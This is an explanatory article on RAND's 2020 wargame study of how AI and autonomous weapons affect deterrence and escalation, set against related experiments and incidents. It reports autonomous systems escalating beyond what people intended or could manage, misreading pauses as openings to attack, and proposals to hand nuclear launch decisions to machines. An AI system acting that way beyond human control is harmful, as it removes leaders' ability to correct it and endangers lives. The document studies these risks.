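# RAND's 2020 wargame study "Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines"

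## The question the study asked and how it was set up

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) examines how artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous weapons could change the way states dissuade one another from using force. RAND, a nonprofit American research institute with a long history of defence work, published the report. Yuna Huh Wong, a wargame designer who studied political science and worked as an operations research analyst for the US Marines, led the team of nine. The other members were John Yurchak, Robert Button, Aaron Frank, Burgess Laird, Osonde Osoba, Randall Steeb, Benjamin Harris and Sebastian Joon Bae. The report is based in part on a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia, in which players represented the states involved.

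Until now, people have decided both how to deter an opponent and whether to hold back. Wong and colleagues ask what happens when machines make some of these decisions on either side. More specifically, they ask whether a crisis runs differently when decisions come at machine speed, what happens to the customary ways states warn each other that they may use force, and where miscalculations could occur. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank that published a detailed account of the study in December 2020, lists three new relationships in addition to people deterring people: people deterring machines, machines deterring people, and machines deterring machines. Commanders may also fail to understand the decisions of their own side's machines, let alone the opponent's.

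The report covers conventional crises and wars. Laird extended the argument to nuclear-armed opponents separately, in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), a commentary on the United States and Russia. RAND calls the report exploratory, and all four of its recommendations are for more work, on deterrence theory, on how new weapons could cause escalation, on how new operating concepts could do so, and on further wargames. RAND had little alternative in 2020 because, as the Sasakawa Peace Foundation pointed out, neither the United States nor China had deployed autonomous fighting systems forward in large numbers, so there were no real crises between such forces to study.

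### Deterrence and its vocabulary

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making the expected losses or risk too high. A coastal state that lines its shore with anti-ship missiles deters a landing if its neighbour's admirals expect to lose more ships than the beach is worth. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, deterrence requires a rational opponent, the means to carry out the threat, and a credible way of communicating the intention. The first condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because an opponent can be rational by standards that the deterring side does not share or understand.

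Extended deterrence means deterring an attack on an ally. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks 2023) cites the American decision in 1961 to send an Army brigade to West Berlin. The brigade could not have held the city against the Soviet army, but its presence meant that an attack on West Berlin would also be an attack on Americans, and so would very probably bring the United States into the war. The political scientist Glenn Snyder compared troops in this position to a plate-glass window that the attacker has to smash on the way in. The ally also has to believe the promise of defense, because a government that expects its protector to leave has good reason to make its own terms with the other side. A garrison of drones might not deter an attacker or reassure an ally as well as a brigade of soldiers would, and much of the RAND study's interest lies in that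 question.

States make such promises believable through signals, which are words or actions meant to show an opponent or ally their intentions and resolve. Sacks takes two methods from the political scientist James Fearon. Leaders can tie their own hands, for instance by publicly promising to defend an ally, so that they would lose credibility if they backed down. They can also sink costs by paying in advance to station forces abroad. Either way, the signal works only if the receiver understands it as the sender meant it.

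Crisis stability is the degree to which deterrence between opponents holds during a confrontation. A crisis is unstable when, for example, two fleets are within range of each other and each could cripple the other in one sudden strike. Neither government wants a war, but each has a reason to fire first, because the side that waits may have little left to fire with. In the RAND commentary, Laird expects weapons that decide at machine speed to increase this fear of waiting and to give leaders less time to talk themselves out of it.

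### Escalation that nobody wanted

A crisis can get worse in two different ways even when neither side wants it to, and the study's findings are hard to understand without distinguishing between them.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side acts deliberately but does not expect its opponent to see the act as escalatory. In a commentary for RAND, Laird imagines a case set in the Baltic around 2030. NATO is trying to drive out a Russian invasion force, and sends swarms of autonomous weapons against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. NATO intends this as an ordinary part of a conventional campaign. It does not foresee that Moscow, whose nuclear forces depend on the same kind of networks, could take the attack for the start of an attempt to disarm Russia.

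Accidental escalation comes from an event that nobody intended, such as a malfunction or a mistaken shot. RAND's summary is a little confusing here because it uses the phrase "inadvertent engagement" for past cases in which autonomous systems engaged friendly or civilian targets, which are accidents in the vocabulary above. RAND suggests that these cases may offer insights into technical accidents with more advanced systems. The summary names no cases, but two from the 2003 invasion of Iraq fit the description closely.

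On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base from a sortie over Iraq, killing its two crew. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the battery had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar) and fired under its self-defence rules. In early April a Patriot also shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that this aircraft had been misclassified as a tactical ballistic missile. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports a third incident, in which an American jet fired on a Patriot radar.

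By Armed Forces Journal's count, US Patriot units fired on eleven targets in that phase of the war. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were these aircraft. The aircraft made up an alarming 18 per cent of the targets fired at, but the share of friendly aircraft in range that were mistaken for missiles must have been far smaller.

CNAS (2017), published by a Washington defence think tank, attributes the Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures, and The Cove likewise finds no single cause for the loss of the Tornado. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, was blunter. According to SpaceNews, which reported on the published summary of the board's classified Patriot report, the board concluded that the system had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets. The board also blamed poor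 identification equipment and a failure to combine Patriot's radar data with those of other sensors. More recently, in December 2024, a US Navy ship mistook an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea for a Houthi missile and shot it down, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both aviators ejected safely.

All these victims were on the same side as the shooter, so the mistakes led to grief and inquiries but not to escalation. An accident between opponents occurred on 3 July 1988, when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew made the decision to fire despite conflicting data, so The Forge, an Australian defence publication, oversimplifies when it attributes the misidentification to the ship's automated Aegis combat system. The reaction matters more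 for deterrence. Washington insisted that the shooting was an accident, but Iran's leaders treated it as deliberate, and Ayatollah Khomeini urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America. Iran did not widen the war, however, and accepted a United Nations ceasefire resolution later that month. The case is therefore good evidence that an opponent may refuse to believe in an accident, but rather weak evidence that this disbelief leads to a larger war.

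### Autonomy, the loop and a grid of four

Whether Patriot was "autonomous" depends on the definition. Laird's RAND commentary calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it selects and engages targets without further human guidance. Blank (2020), in *Technology, Innovation and Modern War*, a set of course notes on military technology, uses a stricter definition, under which a system must put together and choose between courses of action from its own knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. An air-defence battery in automatic mode meets Laird's definition but arguably not Blank's. A broad definition is the useful one for the RAND study, in which an autonomous system is any machine, armed or unarmed and with or without a physical body, that chooses and carries out actions without further human instruction once activated.

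People usually describe human control over such a machine by the person's position relative to a loop. The loop is US Air Force colonel John Boyd's model of combat, in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and the faster side gains the advantage. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) credits the campaign group Human Rights Watch with dividing weapons into three classes on this basis. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody takes part in the decision.

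An officer using the same ship's missile defences may approve every launch, let the system fire while keeping a veto, or leave it to run alone when a salvo is arriving too fast for anyone to follow. A commander can therefore often change the human's role during a crisis, and the players in RAND's game used that choice as a signal. Being in the loop can also give a person less control than it appears to. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation notes that someone who cannot tell why an AI system recommends something may be able to do little except go along with it.

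Wong and colleagues sort autonomous systems along two dimensions, in a figure that the Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes. The first separates autonomy "at rest" (software such as planning tools and expert advisers) from autonomy "in motion" (machines with a physical presence, such as drones and missiles). The second separates decisions made at machine speed from decisions slow enough for people to take part. The examples come from the Sasakawa article, and some may not be RAND's.

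| | At rest (software) | In motion (physical) |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine speed** | A program that counters cyber attacks automatically; human out of the loop | An active protection system that shoots down rockets fired at a vehicle; human out of the loop, or at most on it |
| **Slow enough for people** | Command software that merges sensor data into one picture of the battlefield; human in the loop | A loitering weapon, which circles an area and searches for targets; human can stay in the loop |

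The reason for the grid's top row is that a cyber defence would be too slow if a person had to approve each step, so anyone who wants the defence has to accept that it will act without that approval. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation concludes that faster systems generally carry more risk of escalation, and suspects that moving systems carry more than stationary ones, but it allows exceptions to both rules. A cyber attack moves nothing physical but can still provoke a serious response, and a vehicle's rocket defence is as fast as anything in the grid but threatens mainly rockets.

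These exceptions suggest that it also matters whether a system defends or attacks, which the grid's two lines leave out. The grid is most useful for finding where a human can realistically intervene, but it is a poor guide to how an opponent will interpret the machine's actions. It also treats systems one at a time, whereas in the game a planning system at rest directed warships at sea.

### The game

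Wong described the scenario in a 2020 RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming*. China dominated East Asia, and Washington, Tokyo and Seoul were balancing against it, meaning that they were combining and arming to offset its power. All four had AI and autonomous systems. The question for the players was whether decisions made at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed. Before the game, the designers had also speculated that robots might destroy only other robots and nobody would care much, but people died in the simulated conflict.

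The wargame was exploratory, meaning that people played it to raise possibilities and questions. Researchers run an analytic wargame, by contrast, many times under controlled conditions to test a hypothesis. Wong's argument for exploratory games comes from Thomas Schelling, the economist and RAND wargamer, who remarked that nobody, however clever, can list the things that have not occurred to them. Players who have to respond to a live opponent may stumble on some of those things. A single play-through cannot show how often the same events would happen in reality.

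Judging by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, the two sides divided work between people and machines differently. China had a centralised AI decision-support system called Laoshi and left many battlefield decisions to AI, but its forces at sea still had many people aboard, including on a submarine and on aircraft carriers with little modern equipment. Japan and the United States kept people in charge of decisions and relied more on machines at the front, including uncrewed aircraft for hunting submarines and warship missile defences that could be set to full autonomy. Some of Japan's civilian cargo ships were also uncrewed. South Korea is part of the scenario, but the account doesn't describe it making any moves.

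The foundation attributes a good part of the escalation to this contrast, but its article does not make clear whether the designers assigned the two mixes or the players chose them. The article, RAND's summary and Wong's RAND interview also omit the number of players, their backgrounds, the number of turns, and the name and role of whoever judged the outcome of each move. Pages 39 to 58 of the report, which the foundation cites for the game, may include these details.

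The most important of these gaps is who or what made the "decisions" of Laoshi and the other simulated machines. It is unclear from the three accounts whether they came from a player, an umpire, prewritten rules or software. If a person made them, the AI moves that baffled the American side were a human idea of how a machine might baffle people. That idea could still be good, and useful for planners to encounter before a real crisis, but it would be evidence of what the designers and players expected, not of how any actual system behaves.

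## Inadvertent escalation: how the game moved from signals to deaths

China opened the game by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States answered with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's AI adviser. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, the attack achieved little because China's carriers had so little modern equipment. Japan and the United States then held large exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. They set their warships' missile defences to full autonomy, and China only watched.

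China next attempted to blockade Japan, with its AI directing a single destroyer to close a single port. The move baffled the Americans, who saw no point in it, and the blockade failed. China then escalated to unrestricted submarine operations, a term that normally means attacking merchant ships without warning. It used AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian vessels in port, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship was sunk.

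Nobody had yet died when Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces against the blockade. China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The allies considered this unacceptable and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets near the Senkakus. Some missiles got through the fleets' defences, damaging ships and causing casualties. Japan and the United States withdrew beyond the range of China's missiles, China declared victory, and play ended. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

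Wong told RAND that the first human deaths "really raised the temperature" and that it was a different game afterwards. China's moves fit this account, since it had barely responded to a cyberattack and a large naval exercise but fired on two fleets after losing one crewed submarine. Wong also said that the machines had escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage. That claim is harder to match to the moves, because if the foundation is right that the United States and Japan both kept humans in charge of decisions, people on their side chose to sink the submarine.

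### How much of it was speed

RAND's summary states that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. It gives four other reasons machine decisions could destabilize a crisis: machines decide in ways that differ from human understanding, many countries are willing to use them, nobody has much experience with them, and their capabilities keep changing. Other writers have picked up on speed most readily. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a common worry about "flash wars" between states armed with AI.

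In the RAND commentary, Laird describes how speed might cause escalation. For example, fear of an attack at machine speed increases the pressure to strike first. Once a war has started, the same fear may lead a side that expects to lose at machine speed to escalate early, while it still can.

Laird's other argument applies even to leaders who have no wish to strike first. If a cabinet needs six hours to consider an offer, consult an ally and send a reply, and the weapons fight several engagements in that time, the reply concerns a situation that no longer exists. Leaders lose the time they would use to exchange signals and look for a way out. Laird accepts that outpacing an opponent such as Iraq or Serbia has advantages, but thinks outpacing a nuclear-armed state is different because its leaders need to stay in control of events. Neither argument depends on the two states being the United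 States and Russia.

A side that feared going second would strike first, but the published moves contain no obvious example of this. The American cyberattack came early, but it targeted a data link, and nothing suggests that fear prompted it. The one very large strike came after the loss of the submarine, and the Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes it as retaliation. Fear of what the allies would do next might explain why China fired on whole fleets rather than a single ship, but this is a guess.

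Laird's argument that politics falls behind also fits poorly with most of the play, because blockades and submarine campaigns are slow. A destroyer takes hours or days to reach its station, and merchant ships have to try to leave port before anyone can stop them. The foundation writes that Japan and the United States "finally decided" that China's behaviour was unacceptable, which sounds like people losing patience over a series of provocations rather than having no time to think.

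Speed could have mattered more within individual engagements. The foundation does not say who or what gave the order to shoot down the anti-submarine aircraft or sink the cargo ship. Chinese air defences might have shot down the aircraft before any Chinese officer had considered how Washington would react. The ship could have been sunk in the same way, since China was using AI and drones to stop the traffic. If so, either event would fit Laird's second argument, as a machine's quick decision within a slow campaign that people believed they were running. The allied missile defences, which were shooting at incoming missiles, had the clearest need for machine speed.

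In the published moves, speed explains at most two engagements, and only if machines made the decision to fire. It does not explain why China gave up on a limited blockade or why the allies chose a target with people in it. RAND's researchers watched the game, though, and may have based their finding on good evidence that is not in the published moves.

### The blockade that nobody understood

The single-destroyer blockade is the only move that the Sasakawa Peace Foundation attributes outright to a machine's instructions. The choice was strange mainly because it was so small. Sacks, citing the RAND report, writes that autonomous systems are often programmed to decide quickly and seize any opening they detect, which makes them more likely to escalate where a person would prefer to leave things alone. The blockade looks nothing like that, because it put very little pressure on Japan. If Laoshi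 meant it as a restrained warning, the warning did not get through.

RAND considers two factors to be behind the escalation, the unclear principles of the machines' behaviour and the low psychological threshold for attacking something uncrewed. The first factor worked indirectly. The Americans were bewildered but did not attack the destroyer. The blockade failed, and China then moved to something much harsher. One can infer that the unclear move deprived both sides of a chance to stop at a low level, because China got no response it could treat as a success and the United States saw no limit it might have respected. RAND reports the confusion and the failure but does not say that one caused the other.

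Human planners also make moves that their opponents misread, so misjudgement can cause escalation without machines. The Department of Defense (2014) described a simulated conflict between China, Japan and the United States in which each side misjudged how the others would respond to its deployments. In the second move, China deliberately avoided hitting American forces, but did not realise that another of its attacks was already enough to bring the United States in. The Americans then struck the Chinese mainland, which was China's red line. Later, Japan tried to hit a Chinese carrier because it needed a political victory after a humiliation over the disputed islands, although it did not think the attack was the best strategy.

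The RAND game can't show that Laoshi made misreading more likely than a human staff would have, but there is good reason to expect that it might. When an admiral's own decision is baffling, the other side can consider what an admiral in that position might want, and diplomats can ask the admiral's government. If the admiral is following a recommendation that nobody on the staff can explain, the government may not know the real reason for it.

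### Machines as cheap targets

China sank an uncrewed cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation suggests that these actions may have seemed low-risk because nobody was aboard. If China did see them that way, they are clear cases of inadvertent escalation, because China acted deliberately and expected little reaction but then lost a submarine.

The allies may then have made a similar mistake. They had lost a ship and some aircraft, and sinking one submarine might have seemed a proportionate reply. For China it was the first loss of life in the conflict. It is unknown whether the allied players foresaw a full-scale missile attack, so the sinking can't confidently be called inadvertent escalation.

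They may also have had the option of responding in kind by shooting down the ship-launched drones that China was using to keep Japanese vessels in port. They probably sank the submarine instead because submarines were the main threat to shipping, and downing a few drones would not have reduced that threat. The designers' idea of a war between robots alone would have required both sides to keep targeting machines even when a crewed target mattered more, but the players stopped doing so after two rounds of losses.

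### Who decides and who is in danger

According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND's researchers also drew a more general comparison from the game, based on whether people or machines make most of a side's decisions and whether people or machines make up most of its physical presence on the battlefield.

Risk is lowest when people make the decisions and machines are the ones exposed to attack. People can intervene before a clash grows, and the loss of a machine creates less pressure to retaliate. A miscalculation also does less harm, since it is likely to destroy equipment. Risk is highest when machines make the decisions and people are exposed. Unforeseen events become more likely because nobody can step in, and each one may kill somebody. In the game, Japan and the United States mostly had the safer combination, and China mostly had the dangerous one.

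*Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, an article on nuclear deterrence, describes, second-hand, another case from the RAND study, in which machines both decide and fight. Escalation is then more likely than when people decide, but mistakes do less harm because fewer lives are at stake. The article calls this the most speculative of the findings. Neither the article nor the foundation ranks the traditional arrangement, in which people decide and people are at risk.

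The comparison is sensible, but the game provides only weak evidence for it. China differed from its opponents in both its reliance on AI and its use of a crewed submarine, so the game can't show which did more harm. The labels are also rough, since the allied fleets had crews who suffered casualties as soon as China fired at them. A side's risk also depends on how its opponent reacts to its mix of people and machines. China may have found the allies' uncrewed aircraft tempting targets because they were uncrewed, and the allies' losses then led them to attack Chinese sailors.

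According to the foundation, the safer mix had a drawback, which was that it put Japan and the United States in a passive position and let China decide when to escalate. This is true of the middle of the game, when China chose the blockade, then the submarine campaign, and the allies responded. It is less true of the whole game, since the Americans made the first hostile move and the allies were the first to kill. The roles in the scenario may also explain some of the passivity, because China set out to change the region and the other states were trying to hold it back. Still, the finding is uncomfortable for anybody who hopes that militaries will adopt the safer mix by themselves. The side with the more dangerous arrangement declared victory, and a general who cared mostly about winning might prefer that arrangement.

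Machines are not always the more aggressive decision-makers in other wargames. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compared a human team with an AI in the role of the US National Security Council during a simulated crisis over Taiwan, and found the AI more cautious. The human team decided against using force to defend Kinmen and Matsu, two outlying island groups, but sent escorted ships through China's blockade and told Beijing that it regarded an attack on an American satellite as an act of war. China backed down against the humans and invaded Taiwan when it faced the AI. A single pair of outcomes proves little, and the AI systems of early 2024 are a poor guide to current ones. But the result counts against any simple rule that humans are less aggressive, and it illustrates how restraint can also cause deterrence to fail.

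### Testing the effect of a crew

Researchers can more cleanly test the other half of the comparison, the effect of having people in danger. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested it by running the same short game seven times and changing one fact. The 28 participants had military experience, and about half had worked in air defence or drone operations. Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned them to teams of three to five. Each team acted as an American military planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a crisis between two invented countries, Katunia and its neighbour Dakastan, an American ally.

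In every game, a Katunian missile shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastani airspace, and the wreckage fell in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was an MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

All three crewed-aircraft teams recommended a military strike, and two of them also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the crew's bodies. None of the four drone teams recommended a strike. They preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights, a higher state of alert or a show of force. If three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes regardless of what they had lost, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed group only once in 35 times. That is fairly strong evidence for such a small experiment, although Lin-Greenberg rightly does not base the argument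 on statistics.

The discussions help explain the result. Members of the drone teams joked about burying the survivors, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." Still, several members worried, more than Lin-Greenberg had expected, that Katunia would take advantage if the United States did nothing. The teams that had lost a crew showed some anger, but they too reasoned mostly about preventing the next attack and protecting America's reputation.

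A survey of 158 American military officers had similar results. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued. This suggests that putting a person in danger leads to a stronger response even if the person survives.

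These results are compatible with the RAND game, in which the loss of uncrewed aircraft led directly to the sinking of a submarine, if players tolerate the loss of machines at first but not indefinitely. Lin-Greenberg's teams responded to one shootdown and then stopped, with no live opponent to shoot down another. Lin-Greenberg warns that repeated attacks on drones could bring a harsher response, especially if the losses began to affect what a military could do. In the RAND game, Japan and the United States had already lost a cargo ship, and the aircraft they lost next were hunting the submarines.

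Drones also attract more attacks. Lin-Greenberg reports a separate wargame in which participants were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones when they expected no retaliation. The overall danger therefore depends on both the number of attacks and the reaction to each. If, to use invented numbers, an attack on a drone were a third as likely to cause serious retaliation as an attack on a crewed aircraft but happened five times as often, the total risk would be about two-thirds higher with drones. Nobody has good estimates of either number, which is the main reason people who accept Lin-Greenberg's results can still disagree about whether drones make crises safer.

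### What happened over the Strait of Hormuz

Both sides of that disagreement cite the same real case. In June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy surveillance drone that cost about $130 million. President Trump said, "We had nobody in the drone," and added that a person aboard would have made a big difference. Lin-Greenberg considers this a good example of restraint because the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of bombing.

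The Forge presents Iran's decision to fire as a case of moral hazard, in which people take greater risks because they do not expect to bear the consequences. It argues that Iran fired because it expected little reaction to the loss of a machine, and that it misjudged. Trump ordered a retaliatory strike but cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, out of concern about escalation and proportionality. Cyberattacks hit Iranian radar installations and missile batteries instead.

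Both readings are probably right about different decisions. The absence of a crew seems to have made Iran readier to fire and the United States readier to hold back. The United States still came close to striking, since the president had already ordered the strike and could have let it go ahead. The evidence is better for the American decision because the president, who made it, commented on it publicly. The Forge infers Iran's reasoning from the outcome and from the Soufan Center, a research organisation.

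Two incidents in 2015 allow a neater comparison. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. The next month, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria, as Lin-Greenberg recounts. Moscow may also have been angrier because this was the second shootdown. Deaths do not always lead to strikes. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, the United States mobilised a large force but did not attack.

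The case closest to the RAND game began on 10 February 2018, when an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace. Israel shot it down and then bombed the airbase that had launched it. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during the raid, and Israel responded with strikes on air defences and military positions near Damascus. The exchange continued until Russia intervened. The Forge blames moral hazard for this sequence too, arguing that Iran would hardly have risked a crewed aircraft against Israel's defences. That is plausible, but Israel was responding to an armed intrusion and had not lost a drone, so the case is weak evidence of how states react to losing one. Crewed aircraft did enter the fight at the second step, when Israel wanted to hit something more valuable than a drone.

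## Signalling with crewed, uncrewed and autonomous forces

RAND concluded from the game that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. If an opponent expects a harsher response to killing people than to destroying machines, a government can make a promise believable by putting its own soldiers and sailors at risk. The same reasoning applied to the American brigade in West Berlin. An attacker who only has to destroy some drones might expect a protest instead of a war.

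### Putting people in the way

Strategists call a small force of this kind a tripwire. It works only if the attacker can't get what it wants without killing members of the force, and if their deaths would bring the protector into the war. Lin-Greenberg's experiment supports the second condition, since every team that lost an aircrew recommended a military strike. But a strike on an invented country is a much smaller step than a war with a nuclear power. The experiment also measured only how the victim's side reacted, so it didn't test whether the prospect of that reaction would have stopped the attacker.

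Britain's garrison in the Falkland Islands did not meet the first condition. Fewer than a hundred Royal Marines were defending the islands in April 1982, and Argentina invaded anyway, with orders to avoid killing them. The marines surrendered with none killed. Britain still sent a fleet and retook the islands, so it did not need marines to die before it would fight. But the Falklands were British territory, so they are an imperfect guide to how a government would respond to an attack on an ally.

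Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argue in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) that small garrisons are poor deterrents in general, because they do little to change the local balance of forces and an attacker may hope to seize its objective before reinforcements arrive. In a related argument, Brian Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg write in *Trivial Tripwires?* (2022) that allies care about both the resolve a deployment shows and whether it could fight.

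If they are right, uncrewed forces can also deter by making an attack likely to fail. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that an American defence of the island requires fully autonomous weapons cheap enough to lose in large numbers. Garlauskas (2026), in *Aquatic Tiger*, is more restrained about one such weapon. The wargame it describes found that long-range underwater drones were promising for surveillance and for swarming attacks in chokepoints but vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait, and that large numbers of them would be useful but not decisive.

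Drones may also make some threats easier to believe. A president who would hesitate to send pilots over a defended coast has less reason to hesitate over drones, and the opponent knows this. But a government is more likely to respond to an attack on its forces if they have crews. RAND's finding is therefore more convincing for small forces whose main job is to stand in an attacker's path than for large ones meant to sink an invasion fleet.

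### Replacing crews with drones

RAND also found that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a reduced security commitment. This can be true alongside the first finding, even though the two seem to conflict. An ally judges a protector's commitment by everything the protector does, including its bases, exercises and public promises, while an attacker deciding whether to fire cares more about the forces in front of it.

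Suppose the United States has six crewed patrol aircraft in Japan and replaces two of them with eight drones. Tokyo gets more hours of surveillance and sees that Washington has spent money on new equipment and kept its base and most of its crews. In the terms Sacks borrows from Fearon, the United States has sunk more costs while its hands are about as tied as before. But a Chinese pilot who meets one of the drones has less to fear from shooting it down than he would with a crewed aircraft, so deterrence is weaker there even though the overall commitment looks the same.

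The findings diverge as uncrewed units replace crewed ones. Replacing the last crewed unit removes the people whose deaths would have made it hard for the protector to stay out of a war, and the ally may notice this even if each earlier replacement looked like modernisation. The ally could also change its mind in a crisis if the protector lost several drones and did nothing, which would show how little the drones were worth as a pledge. The players never saw this happen, because Japan and the United States responded to the loss of their uncrewed aircraft.

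RAND does not specify in its summary whether allies or opponents saw no reduction in commitment. Replacing crewed forces with drones could satisfy allies but still tempt opponents, so the finding offers limited reassurance to a government planning to rely on drones for extended deterrence.

### Giving up control to make a threat believable

Players also varied their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve and commitment. The logic goes back to Schelling and the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window should win, because only the other driver can then prevent the crash.

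Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, apply this to nuclear threats. A leader who threatens a nuclear-armed state may well back down, because carrying out the threat would invite devastating retaliation. The opponent knows this and may defy the threat. The prospect of retaliation won't stop a computer unless someone programs it to weigh the consequences, so giving it the decision removes one reason to doubt the threat. People still have to build the system and switch it on, and they may keep a way to override it.

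The Soviet Union built a partial version, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. Once activated, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost its link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker, so a person still made the final decision. Dead Hand could help ensure retaliation, but because Moscow kept it secret during the Cold War, it could not deter an opponent who didn't know about it.

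In the game, the allies set their warships' missile defences to full autonomy. The crews could presumably switch them back at any time, so the decision was not irreversible. The setting also committed the ships only to shooting at whatever the system took for an incoming missile. China merely observed, and its next move was the single-destroyer blockade. China may have missed the signal or dismissed it as part of an exercise. It could also have understood the setting and concluded that missile defences were no danger to a destroyer sitting outside a port.

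An opponent can't respond to a ship's defences being switched from manual to automatic unless it can detect the change, and the ship looks much the same from outside in either mode. A government can announce the change, but it could make the same announcement without changing anything. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, thinks that autonomy may make threats more credible if a state can signal it effectively, but that the opacity of AI and the incentives for secrecy make this especially hard. A navy that proved exactly how its system decides when to fire would also help an opponent defeat that system.

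Even a visible autonomy setting can mean several things. The Belfer Center wants full autonomy because radio links to human operators may not survive jamming. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) found in a tabletop game that remotely operated combat vehicles did worse than fully autonomous ones (*An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*). A commander might therefore raise the setting just to fight better, and an opponent could take that for a threat. Lonergan adds that the United States and China have struggled even to agree on what human control of AI-enabled weapons means.

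A threat also has to include a promise that the opponent will be safe if it complies. Lonergan argues that delegating decisions to machines can undermine this promise, especially when the opponent doesn't know whether anyone can call the machine off. Delegation that makes a threat believable can therefore also give the opponent less reason to comply.

### Testing automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the steering-wheel logic with survey experiments in Britain. Their scenario is set in 2030, after a Russian invasion of Estonia. Participants first read that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. They then read an explicit threat from him to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one form of the threat, Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other, an AI system would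 launch automatically when Russia's early-warning systems detected the NATO attack.

The researchers asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and whether Britain should cross it anyway. They also asked about the risk of a launch by mistake. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat under Putin's control.

| Sample | Nuclear use seemed more likely | Less support for crossing the line | Accident seemed more likely |
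|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | Yes, by over 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | No clear difference | Yes |
| 117 Members of Parliament, October 2024 | No clear difference | Yes, by about 9 points | No clear difference |

In the first sample, 20 per cent of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the other explicit threat. The automated threat in that sample included a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence from the later studies, making the test harder and fairer.

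Making the threat explicit accounted for much of the effect by itself. In the first study, 35 per cent of participants thought Russian nuclear use likely after the vague warning and 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Support for using missiles and strike aircraft fell from 54 to 45 per cent. The explicit threats also worked against Russia, because they made the public see Russia as more dangerous and made people more willing to raise defence spending.

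The politicians' results are the most relevant to real crises and also the strangest. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent under either explicit threat, yet they were less willing to defy the automated one, though the difference was only 0.18 on the seven-point scale of opposition. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, and so more anxious to avoid the worst case. Alternatively, an unprecedented automated system might have given them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. Both explanations differ somewhat from the steering-wheel logic, which works by making the threat more believable.

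The experiments also told participants that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was switched on. Real governments would rarely have such certainty, and Schwartz and Horowitz accept that doubt about the system's status could weaken the threat. The evidence therefore modestly supports the idea that automation can add pressure once the opponent knows about it. It offers little help in judging a conventional warship's defences, where the stakes are lower and the opponent may not know how they are set.

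### Misreading a pause

RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially signals of de-escalation. In the RAND commentary, Laird gives the example of one side reducing its operations to show restraint or make room for negotiations. Autonomous weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat the lull as a chance to attack harder. They might also mistake a show of resolve for preparations to strike.

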